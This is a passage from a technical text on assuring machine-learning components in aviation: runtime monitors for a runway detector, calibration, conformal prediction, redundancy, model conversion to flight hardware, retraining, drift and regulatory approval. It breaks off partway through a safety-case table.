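An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data, including differences that nobody listed in advance. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, too many to compare directly, so the detector first reduces the image to a much shorter list of numbers. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, can do this. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar one. Other detectors measure how far the component's own internal values lie from those for training images. All of these detectors can miss a difference that the reduction removed.

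Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports average shares of 53 to 60 per cent for three common methods on four standard image sets.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 655 photographs that were mislabelled in ImageNet and show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detection methods on eight classifiers, and the best pairing wrongly accepted 64.4 per cent of the photographs. Every other approach they tried, including models that match images with text, accepted at least 51 per cent.

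For the best methods, the share was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, another recent benchmark. The new photographs are unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for known classes. Results on them are a reasonable guide to how often a detector would miss a scene that resembles a known class, such as a straight road that looks like a runway, but a poor one for completely strange scenes.

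A developer cannot fully establish before deployment how well a monitor will work. The National Academies point out that novelty detection assumes the training data vary in every important direction in which new inputs will differ. A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change. In tests on robot-control models, *RESCUE* (2026) found that a monitor set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on validation data had a rate of 26.5 per cent in the evaluation, while a different type of monitor had a rate of only 2.3 per cent.

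### Three monitors on runway images

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily one the component gets wrong, and many errors occur on familiar images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* therefore combines three monitors around a small runway detector:

- a check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the domain;
- an unfamiliar-input check based on brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges;
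- an internal check that compares values near the network's output with those recorded for correct detections.

The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. This is a strict count, because a predicted box that overlapped the true one by less than 70 per cent counted as an error.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
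| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors reduced undetected errors to 10.5 per cent of images, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. Of the remaining outputs, 17.7 per cent were still wrong, so a pilot could trust a displayed runway only slightly more than before.

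The internal check was the most selective. The operating-conditions check should reject images outside the domain even when the detector is right about them, so not all its rejections of correct outputs are faults. The experiment also used deliberately simple methods, but its conclusion is still that these monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

False alarms also count towards the runway detector's limit of about one loss of guidance in 1,000 flight hours. At one approach per hour, a monitor that wrongly removed guidance on 5 per cent of approaches would cause 50 times as many losses as the limit allows.

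### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The scores are calibrated if answers scored 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other scores. Cima and colleagues report that neural networks tended to be well calibrated in 2005, but those trained with later methods often were not.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "runway" and 2 for "taxiway". The usual conversion gives a confidence in "runway" of

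e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 0.88

If such answers are right only 73 per cent of the time, dividing both scores by 2 corrects the confidence:

e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

The developer has only one constant to fit, so this takes little data.

A confidence estimate can be well calibrated and still not help a monitor detect errors. A detector that gives a misleading output on one approach in 1,000 could report 99.9 per cent confidence every time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same on the bad approach as on all the others. To be useful, the estimate also has to vary with the difficulty of the image.

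Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network that outputs a position and a standard deviation, typically about one pixel, for each runway corner. The predictions were well calibrated on validation images, though the standard deviations needed to be about 20 per cent larger. On unfamiliar images, the network can be severely wrong and still assign high confidence to its predictions, so a confidence threshold cannot replace a check on the inputs.

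### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a margin around each new output. It works with any model and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

Suppose a component estimates the distance to the runway. The developer collects 999 approaches not used in training, picks one random frame from each, and sorts the 999 errors by size. If a new approach comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99 per cent chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest of the 999. If that 990th error is 40 metres, the component can report "1,500 metres, plus or minus 40", and the true distance will lie within the margin at least 99 per cent of the time.

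For *n* calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the developer uses the error at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If *k* is larger than *n*, the method gives no finite margin. A miss rate of 1 per cent therefore requires at least 99 approaches, and a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ at least 99,999. Conformal prediction still needs large amounts of data when the failure rate must be very low.

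The guarantee holds only on average. If heavy rain affects 1 per cent of approaches, the margin could be too small on every rainy approach and the component would still meet its 99 per cent target. The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so the margin calculated from one sample may cover more or less than 99 per cent of approaches. With 999 approaches in the sample, its true coverage will usually be between 98.3 and 99.5 per cent.

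The new data must also resemble the calibration data. If the aircraft gets a different camera and the errors double, the guarantee on the 40-metre margin no longer holds. Shakhovska and colleagues list conformal coverage among the measures that cannot tell their good models from their bad ones until an input that was idle during certification becomes active.

The guarantee changes again when a monitor uses the result to decide when to trust a component. Suppose a classifier returns a set of labels that contains the right one 99 per cent of the time. For half of the images the set is {runway, taxiway}, and the monitor rejects these as ambiguous. If those sets always contain the right label, all the errors are in the other half, so 2 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

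Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to runway detectors. Their landing system crops the image to the runway before locating its corners, so the predicted box must contain the whole runway. Without this method, the two detectors scored about 97 and 98 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap, but about 1 when a box also had to contain the whole runway.

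Each of the box's four sides had its own margin, calculated to allow a miss rate of 7.5 per cent, a quarter of the 30 per cent allowed overall. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, above the 70 per cent target, and were 11 to 16 per cent larger in linear size. A landing system needs a far higher target. For an overall miss rate of one in 1,000, each side would be allowed 0.025 per cent, which requires at least 3,999 calibration examples and probably much larger boxes.

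### Checking whether an output is physically possible

A monitor can also reject an output that contradicts known facts, such as the shape of a runway. Valentin and colleagues adapted a check that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals:

1. The network locates the four runway corners in the image and estimates its uncertainty about each.
2. The program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners.
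3. It calculates where the corners would appear from there.
4. It compares these points with the network's corners and rejects the output if they differ too much.

The four corners supply eight coordinates, while position and attitude have only six unknowns. The two spare measurements make the check possible. If the network's errors match its stated uncertainties, the total mismatch *S* (a sum of squares, each measured in standard deviations) exceeds a threshold *t* with probability

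P(*S* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/2)

A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. If the true standard deviations are 20 per cent larger than the network's estimates, the same threshold gives about eight.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted all four corners, so the check rejected the output. Valentin and colleagues then introduced an error of the same size into the other validation cases, and the resulting mismatches were clearly separate from the normal ones.

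The check fails when the errors are consistent with one another. If the network mistakes a parallel runway of the same length and width for the expected one, the four corners still fit a possible aircraft position. The landing system that Durand and colleagues describe therefore has a health monitor that also checks whether this is the expected runway and whether the network's confidence is high enough. The system can also obtain guidance from satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing system.

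### Handing over to a simpler backup

For components that control a vehicle, the safe reaction may be to hand over to a simpler controller. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the painted centreline while taxiing. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far from the line, or if a conventional vision program finds the line somewhere else. An autoencoder can also stop the aircraft when an image looks unfamiliar, but the designers did not rely on this for safety.

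This design is attractive because the monitor, the switch and the backup can all be conventional software. ASTM F3269-17, an American standard for drones, uses it to limit what a complex function can do, even if nobody has fully assured that function. EASA did not recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

Cima and colleagues accept the design where it is feasible but raise several objections. Stopping is not safe on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The monitor may also need to be as capable as the component. For example, it can flag an aircraft that a traffic detector missed only if it detects that aircraft itself. The handover can cause unexpected behaviour, and even a perfect monitor does not make the component work more often. They therefore propose a high assurance level for the network, its tracking software and its input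 monitor together, and they would not lower that level if a backup were added.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the backup to help. In one set of robot tests in *RESCUE*, the chance to recover often disappeared early in the task. An alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73 per cent of the failures that had been recoverable at some point.

The design suits the taxiing aircraft because conventional instruments can measure the danger and the aircraft can usually stop. It is harder to apply when a camera is the only source of the information.

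### Redundant models and sensors

Designers can also run several detectors and combine their answers. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) discuss three voting rules, which accept objects reported by any detector, by at least half, or only by all of them. Accepting any report reduces missed objects but lets through every false one. Requiring agreement removes many false objects but misses more real ones. In their example, two detectors are run on a scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. Accepting any report therefore finds the person and the bicycle, but no voting rule can recover an object that both detectors missed.

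Redundancy is most valuable when failures are independent. Two independent detectors that each fail on one approach in 1,000 fail together on one in a million. If their failures have a correlation ρ, the joint rate is

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?*, measured correlations close to 0.60 even between networks with different designs, starting weights and training data. At that value, the two detectors fail together on about 6 approaches in 10,000, which is 600 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The second detector therefore makes up for only about 40 per cent of the first one's failures.

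Those experiments used small images of characters and everyday objects, so the exact figure may not apply to runways. Zouzou and colleagues compared two runway detectors on the same images and found no clear relation between how well their boxes fitted the runways. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because most of the boxes were good and the comparison does not show how often both detectors fail badly.

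Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to have uncorrelated errors, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to get the full benefit of independent errors. Real sensors can differ more than these views did. Glare affects cameras but not radar, for example, although heavy rain can affect both.

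Independent failures would also greatly reduce the testing needed. A developer could show that two detectors fail together on at most one approach in 100,000 by testing each on about 1,170 approaches without a failure. But if each detector fails once in 1,000 approaches, the correlation between their failures must be below 0.009 to meet that limit, and confirming this from joint failures alone takes about as much data as testing the pair directly.

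### What it takes to validate a monitor

The runway detector's monitor has to catch 99 per cent of misleading outputs. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor must be tested on 299 errors and miss none. At one error per 1,000 approaches, collecting those errors takes about 299,000 approaches. Testing the detector and monitor together against the limit of 10⁻⁵ per approach takes about 299,600 approaches, so testing the monitor separately barely reduces the number needed.

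Dividing the target differently hardly changes this.

| Detector misleads on | Monitor may miss | Errors to catch without a miss | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 approaches | 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 290,000 |

If a detector makes fewer errors, its monitor can be less reliable, but the developer also has fewer errors on which to test the monitor. Adding a monitor therefore reduces the testing needed only if the developer can provoke failures or prove the monitor's effect in another way.

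### When provoked failures are a fair sample

A developer can easily produce 299 errors by adding noise to images, but these errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. In the runway experiment, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught about 20 per cent of the errors on the original test images. When the researchers added noise, it rejected nearly every image and so caught practically all the errors. A developer who tested with noise alone would therefore have reported an almost perfect monitor. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, however, it caught only 16 per cent.

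Provoked failures are a fair sample if they have the same causes as natural ones, in the same proportions and at the same strength. The developer can correct the proportions by testing each cause separately:

overall miss rate = Σ *w*꜀*m*꜀

Here *w*꜀ is the share of natural errors with cause *c*, and *m*꜀ is the share of those errors that the monitor misses. If noise and frosted-glass blur each caused half of the natural errors, the monitor in the experiment would catch about 58 per cent of them.

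The share of errors due to each cause has to be estimated from natural errors, which are scarce. Suppose a developer has found 30 and can reproduce the cause of every one. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 9.5 per cent of all natural errors could still have some other cause. If the monitor missed all of those, it would exceed its limit of 1 per cent. To rule this out by observation alone, the developer would need 299 natural errors, all with causes that can be reproduced.

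The developer can avoid that only with a monitor that detects errors regardless of their cause. The geometric check comes close. It detects an impossible set of corners whether glare, noise or a bad label caused it, so developers can test it by moving the corners in the network's output, as Valentin and colleagues did. But developers still need evidence of how often natural errors produce a wrong set of corners that is physically possible.

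Comparing the camera's position estimate with one from an independent sensor can provide a stronger argument. Suppose an output is misleading if the position is wrong by more than 50 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm when the camera and satellite positions differ by more than 30 metres. Every misleading output then triggers the alarm whenever the satellite position is accurate to within 20 metres. The developer can check that accuracy on ordinary approaches, without waiting for the detector to fail, and 299 representative approaches, all with satellite errors within 20 metres, would be enough to support the 99 per cent claim.

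Comparing the camera and satellite positions works only if the satellite position is as accurate on the approaches where the camera fails as it is on others. That is plausible because the two sensors rely on different physics, but the designers must also look for causes of error that affect both. For example, if the aircraft is flying at 70 metres a second, a one-second processing delay common to both sensors would put both positions 70 metres behind the aircraft, and they would still agree.

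## Keeping the evidence valid on the target computer and after retraining

Developers collect most of their evidence on a workstation, where the trained model runs in the software that trained it. The aircraft runs a converted copy on a much smaller computer, and a few years later it may run a retrained version. Both are different programs from the one on the workstation, so the developer has to show that the test results and proofs still apply.

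### Why a model file can have more than one meaning

Developers usually move a model to its target computer by exporting it to a common file format. A popular choice is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), whose specification defines a graph of operations, standard data types and built-in operators.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating the properties that verification tools check, points out that the ONNX format has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically exact definition of what a file computes. The format also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 sets of operators by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. In a third of the reported converter failures, the converted model behaved incorrectly.

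Many such errors come from ordinary conventions. *TorchLean* (2026) lists padding, the order of data in memory, number types, preprocessing, and layers left in training mode. In the case of padding, a filter that combines each pixel with one neighbour needs an extra column of zeros at the edge of the image to return as many columns as it received. If the training software adds the column on the right and the target software adds it on the left, the whole output shifts by one pixel. With a camera that has 50 pixels per degree, this shifts the apparent position of a runway 6 km away by about 2 metres sideways, and the shifts from several such layers can add up.

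The ambiguity affects proofs too. If the verification tool and the code generator interpret the file differently, the tool proves a property of a function that the aircraft does not run.

### How arithmetic and compilers change the outputs

Because of rounding, a network's outputs depend slightly on the order of additions and on the processor's instructions. Some processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. On a machine with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0 if the product is first rounded to 1.02, but 0.0001 if only the final result is rounded. Whether this instruction is used often depends on the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions.

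Parallel processors may even add numbers in a different order on each run. In a talk at the 2026 DATE workshop *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, David Defour of the University of Perpignan counted this as an approximation and argued that such approximations change how a network functions in some cases. A frozen network is therefore fully repeatable only if its implementation fixes the order of the calculations.

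Small number formats save memory and time but lose precision. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip design that multiplies 8-bit integers, adds up the products in 32 bits and truncates the results to 8 bits. Keeping only the lowest eight bits of 300, for example, would leave 44, so the developer has to scale the numbers to fit.

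The original compiler for this chip, TVM, transforms a network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the model. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a replacement that pads each matrix with zeros, splits it into blocks the chip can handle, and then encodes the blocks. Engineers can inspect the output of each step. So far they have compiled only LeNet-5, a very small image network, and run it in simulators.

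### Exact or approximate replication

With exact replication, the target computer produces the same bits as the trained model for every input, so all the laboratory results remain valid. With approximate replication, the outputs may differ by up to a stated amount ε, and the developer must show that the model still meets its requirements.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, propose a method for the approximate case in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025). They wanted to avoid repeating every test on the target computer. They also wanted to avoid reverse-engineering the training software, because that is costly and the results apply to only one version of the software.

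The method sets aside part of the permitted error for the conversion. If a measure of error must not exceed *R*, the trained model's error must not exceed *R* − *g*, where *g* covers the largest increase in error from shifting outputs by up to ε. For the mean absolute error, *g* equals ε. One test network estimates a helicopter's weight, scaled to a range of about 0 to 1. Its mean error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the conversion could shift each output by up to 0.017 without pushing the error over the limit.

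How small ε can be depends on how much the model's description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each including the previous one.

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical functions on real numbers | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | The order of additions |
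| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | The processor's registers and special instructions |
| SL3 | The use of the hardware, and the rounding | Nothing, so the outputs are identical |

ONNX roughly reaches SL0, although some operator definitions lack critical details. It falls short of SL1 because it does not define what happens when a result is too large.

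The team then converted the weight estimator to several number formats and compared the outputs on 4,288 samples. The strictest limit on ε, 0.008, came from R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the model accounts for.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a flight computer | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
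| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The limit of 0.008 is too high because the formula behind it is correct only if the conversion shifts every output by the same amount. The formula uses the model's bias, its average signed error, to calculate how much the mean squared error can grow. Suppose a model makes two errors, +1 and −1, so its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If the conversion adds 0.1 to the first output and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the mean squared error rises to 1.21, but the formula gives a maximum of 1.01. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error makes the formula safe and lowers the limit to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version is right at the limit.

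The method keeps its main advantage after this correction. Comparing two versions of a model does not require correct answers, so the developer can use any number of unlabelled inputs. As in an accuracy test, if about 299,600 random inputs show no difference above ε, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that such differences occur on at most one input in 100,000. Valot and colleagues used the test set for simplicity. They point out that EASA's objective IMP-08 also limits this check to the test set, which may not be enough.

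If the conversion changes each score by at most ε, a classifier's answer can change only when its top two scores differ by at most 2ε. If 40 correct answers in 10,000 have a margin this small, the conversion can lower accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### The SONNX safety profile

SONNX, or Safe ONNX, is a working group in the ONNX community that is trying to remove ambiguities from the ONNX format. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the University of Minho and Critical Software, according to Critical Software's announcement, *Dependable AI*. The group is defining a profile, a restricted version of the format with exact rules for safety-critical use. Files that follow the profile should remain ordinary ONNX files.

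*SAIV26 / Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* is a public repository of the group's work on individual operators. Each operator is described in words, formulas and examples, along with the restrictions the profile adds. From this description, the researchers write two formal versions in Why3, a program verification tool. The abstract version defines the mathematics, and the concrete version works on data structures that a C program can use. They prove that the concrete version correctly implements the abstract one, then generate C code from the concrete version.

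A related paper does the same for whole graphs. Its abstract version leaves open the order in which independent operations run, and its concrete version fixes one order. Developers can test faster implementations against the resulting reference program, which would give the aircraft's code and the verification tools a common standard of correctness. However, the published repository covers only a subset of operators.

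### The helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators estimate the weight by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and load using pessimistic assumptions. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and predictions of how long mechanical parts last. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) take a machine learning estimator from requirements to implementation on two types of avionics processor, assuming assurance level C.

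The network reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart during take-off. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information from each step to the next.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, relative to maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| R² | Above 80% | 84.9% |
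| Mean error in service, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2.0% |
| R² in service, with 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Change in the scaled output when every input moves by the smallest possible step | Below 0.001 | Met in 16-bit integer and 32-bit floating point |
| Outputs identical to the trained model's | On the whole test set | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

The confidence limits come from bootstrapping, which here meant drawing 10,000 new samples from the test results and measuring how much the average varied between them. The test set had 2,110 samples, more than the 1,811 required by a simpler formula.

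These requirements control the average error, which can be low even when some errors are dangerously large. If one estimate in 20 were wrong by 20 per cent and the others by 1 per cent, the mean error would be only 1.95 per cent. The last layer also restricts the output to the range between the empty weight and the maximum take-off weight, so the component cannot report that a helicopter is overloaded. A function that warns of overloading would need a different output range and a limit on large errors.

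This time the team chose exact replication. Only one configuration failed, because its compiler used fused multiply-add instructions. A stricter compiler setting removed them and restored identical outputs. A 16-bit version can match exactly only if the reference model uses the same 16-bit arithmetic, so accuracy must also be measured on that reference model.

The team also changed the network to make it easier to verify. Standard LSTMs use exponentials, which are slow to compute, and the exported model contained functions without an upper limit. The team replaced these with functions that limit their output to between 0 and 1. They could then use the interval method from robustness proofs to show that no intermediate result exceeds the range of its number format. The new functions change what the model computes, so it may need further training to recover its accuracy.

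Valot and colleagues used ONNX to transfer the model, but rebuilt the algorithm in Scade, a design tool with a qualified code generator. They object to SONNX because few machine learning developers use it and because its strict operator definitions prevent optimisation for particular hardware. This criticism comes partly from within the project, since Nicolas Valot also co-wrote a paper on SONNX. The objection about optimisation is strongest if the aircraft's code must follow the reference program operation by operation. Developers can still optimise if they only have to test their code against the reference program and allow a difference of ε.

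In this case, the component must also finish within 1 millisecond. Certification requires the worst-case execution time, the longest the program could take. This is easier to determine for the estimator because its loops have fixed lengths and its branches take about equally long. The team measured ordinary running times and found no difficulty meeting the deadline, but a full analysis would add margins for memory delays and interference between processor cores.

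### What has to be redone after retraining

Most evidence about the old model's behaviour no longer applies after retraining, but evidence about the requirements and the software around the weights can remain valid if the developer has kept them separate.

Valot and colleagues store the weights as a parameter data item, a DO-178C term for data that affect a program's behaviour without changing its code. They also require the weights' total size, by a standard measure, to stay below its value before training. Since the code has to be safe for any weights within that limit, the same code can run a retrained model. Training usually keeps the weights within the limit but isn't guaranteed to, so they check the weights after each training run.

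| Evidence | After retraining with the same network design |
|---|---|
| Operational domain and requirements | Review, and extend if the new version must cover new conditions |
| Data quality | Check the new data, and check that none of them duplicate test data |
| Accuracy | Test again, with new recordings if the developer used old test failures in retraining |
| Robustness proofs | Run again for the same properties |
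| Explanations | Repeat the search for unwanted cues |
| Monitors | Recalibrate, and test on the new model's errors |
| Software code | Keep, if the new weights stay within the proven limits |
| Match between trained and deployed model | Compare again |
| Worst-case running time | Keep, if the code and memory layout are unchanged and no operation's duration depends on the weights |

Monitors need recalibrating after a network is retrained, which is easy to overlook. Thresholds based on the network's internal values are no longer valid when the weights change, and a conformal margin calculated from the old model's errors may not hold for the new one.

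### Finding a rare case that has become worse

A new version can improve on average while getting worse in a condition that few tests include. If glare affects one approach in 10,000, a test of 2,995 approaches has only a 26 per cent chance of including any glare.

Developers can detect failures introduced by retraining with a regression set, a collection of recordings for each known rare condition. If the new version fails on 10 per cent of glare approaches, 29 recordings of such approaches have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. Engineers should keep part of the set out of any retraining.

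Comparing the old and new versions on recordings from service can also reveal conditions that nobody listed. Suppose both versions process 100,000 recorded approaches and disagree on 80. Engineers need to examine only those 80 to find the change in the number of errors. If the new version is right on 55 and the old one on 25, the new version makes 30 fewer errors overall. But if 20 of its 25 new errors occurred in the 1,000 approaches made in heavy rain, and it corrected none of the old errors there, the failure rate in heavy rain has risen by two percentage points.

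### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in service conditions that makes earlier evidence less relevant, even if the weights stay the same. In the simplest case, familiar conditions become more or less common. Under the earlier plan for testing rain separately, the runway detector could fail on up to 2 per cent of approaches in heavy rain and 0.08 per cent of the others. With heavy rain on 1 per cent of approaches, this just meets the overall limit of one in 1,000. If heavy rain rises to 3 per cent of approaches, the same tests support only a weaker limit of about 1.4 in 1,000. The operator can detect the increase in heavy rain from weather records alone.

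A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers is harder to notice. If an operator fits more efficient rotor blades, a helicopter needs less power at the same weight, and the estimator may report too low a weight even though every input is still within its permitted range. To find the error, the operator has to compare the estimates with another source, for example by weighing some of the helicopters.

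Engineers can detect a rise in the detector's error rate fairly quickly from field data if they compare its output with satellite positions after landing. A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying five approaches a day, makes 15,000 approaches in 30 days. At the permitted rate of one error in 1,000 approaches, engineers should expect 15 errors. If they investigate whenever there are 25 or more, about 1 per cent of monthly checks will lead to an investigation by chance when the rate has not risen. If the error rate doubles, they have an 84 per cent chance of noticing within a month.

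Errors that also escape the monitor are much harder to track. At the permitted rate of one in 100,000, the same fleet would have one such error every 200 days on average, so it could take years to notice that the rate had doubled.

### How authorities approve changes

EASA addresses drift through continuous safety assessment. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to decide in advance which data to record, and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, so that they can check in service whether the assumptions behind their approval still hold. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect drift, falling performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

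If the assessment reveals a problem and the company retrains the model, the usual European rules for design changes apply to the new version. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. EASA approves major changes, and an approved design organisation can approve minor ones. Under EASA's guidance for conventional software, changes to level A or B code are generally major, while changes to level C code are major only if they are deep, such as a redesign for a new processor. New weights for a level C network might look minor under that guidance because the code stays the same, yet they could change every output. The classification should therefore depend on the component's behaviour as well as its code.

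The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A 2022 amendment to US law allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the acceptance criteria;
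- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer of a tumour detector could plan to retrain it on images from two more types of scanner. The protocol might require new test data from several hospitals and forbid release if the share of tumours found falls for any patient group. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

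Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer commits to a test before seeing the results, so it cannot switch to a more favourable test later. But the FDA does not examine those results before release, so a badly designed protocol could let through several bad updates. In the European process, the company classifies and justifies each change when the change is ready. EASA can then examine a major change in detail, but a company with a small, urgent correction may have to wait.

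A developer could use continuous safety assessment to detect when a model needs retraining, and a change control plan to set the conditions for releasing the new version.

### Why the aviation drafts exclude learning in service

EASA's proposed rule and ED-324 both exclude components that learn while operating. EASA, quoted by Halldale, describes this exclusion as one of the limits that keep early applications manageable.

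The limits of the evidence explain the exclusion of learning in operation better than general caution does. A test of 2,995 approaches supports a claim about only the set of weights tested. If 100 aircraft each adjusted their weights after every flight, the fleet would have 100 different untested models after each aircraft had flown once. Engineers could not compare each new version with the old one or rerun the proofs before the next flight. An accident investigator would also need the exact weights in use at the time of the accident.

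Data collected in flight also rarely comes with correct labels to train on. A detector trained on its own outputs would reinforce its errors. One trained on satellite positions would learn any error in the satellite system, so the two would no longer be independent checks on each other.

A component that learns in service could adapt quickly to a new camera or to changed runway markings. Offline retraining provides most of this benefit with some delay, and lets the developer test the new version before any aircraft uses it. The FDA is less restrictive, and its guidance on change control plans covers both automatic and manual updates, provided that the plan sets their limits and specifies how the manufacturer will test them.

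## Assembling the safety case and obtaining approval

By the time a component is ready for approval, several teams have produced hazard analyses, test logs, proofs, monitor trials and conversion records. A safety case connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misleads on at most one approach in 1,000". Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, for example that the tested approaches are a fair sample of those in service.

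### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case around a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divided the work into 17 activities in six stages. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, expanded the last stage and worked through the method for a car that has to recognise stop signs:

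1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis and allocate some to the component, without yet mentioning machine learning. The component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into requirements on the model, covering at least performance and robustness. The example requires a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. The model must keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.
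3. **Data.** They define what makes the data relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and test on the internal set.
5. **Verification.** They check the chosen model against its requirements on new inputs, and with formal proofs where possible.
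6. **Deployment.** They list their assumptions about the hardware, sensors and operating conditions, repeat tests on the target computer and plan the monitoring.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, which is a diagram of claims, assumptions and evidence with blanks for product details. If the results of a stage are bad, the team returns to an earlier one.

Safety is most easily lost in the second stage. A single score can hide a shortfall in one of the three original requirements, so Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the threshold also satisfies each of them. The original requirements need checking too. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent rate of false signs allows 360 false detections an hour, which is acceptable only if later processing removes them.

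### A safety case for the runway detector

The top claim is that, within its operational domain, the runway detector gives undetected misleading output on at most one approach in 100,000. Seven smaller claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements control every hazard | Hazard assessment, reviewed by pilots and safety engineers | A hazard nobody listed |
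| 2. The test approaches represent the operational domain | Comparison with weather records and flight logs | A condition nobody recorded |
| 3. The detector misleads on at most 1 approach in 1,000, and the pilot loses guidance on at most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 approaches with no misleading output and no alarm | Approaches that share the same weather or runway |
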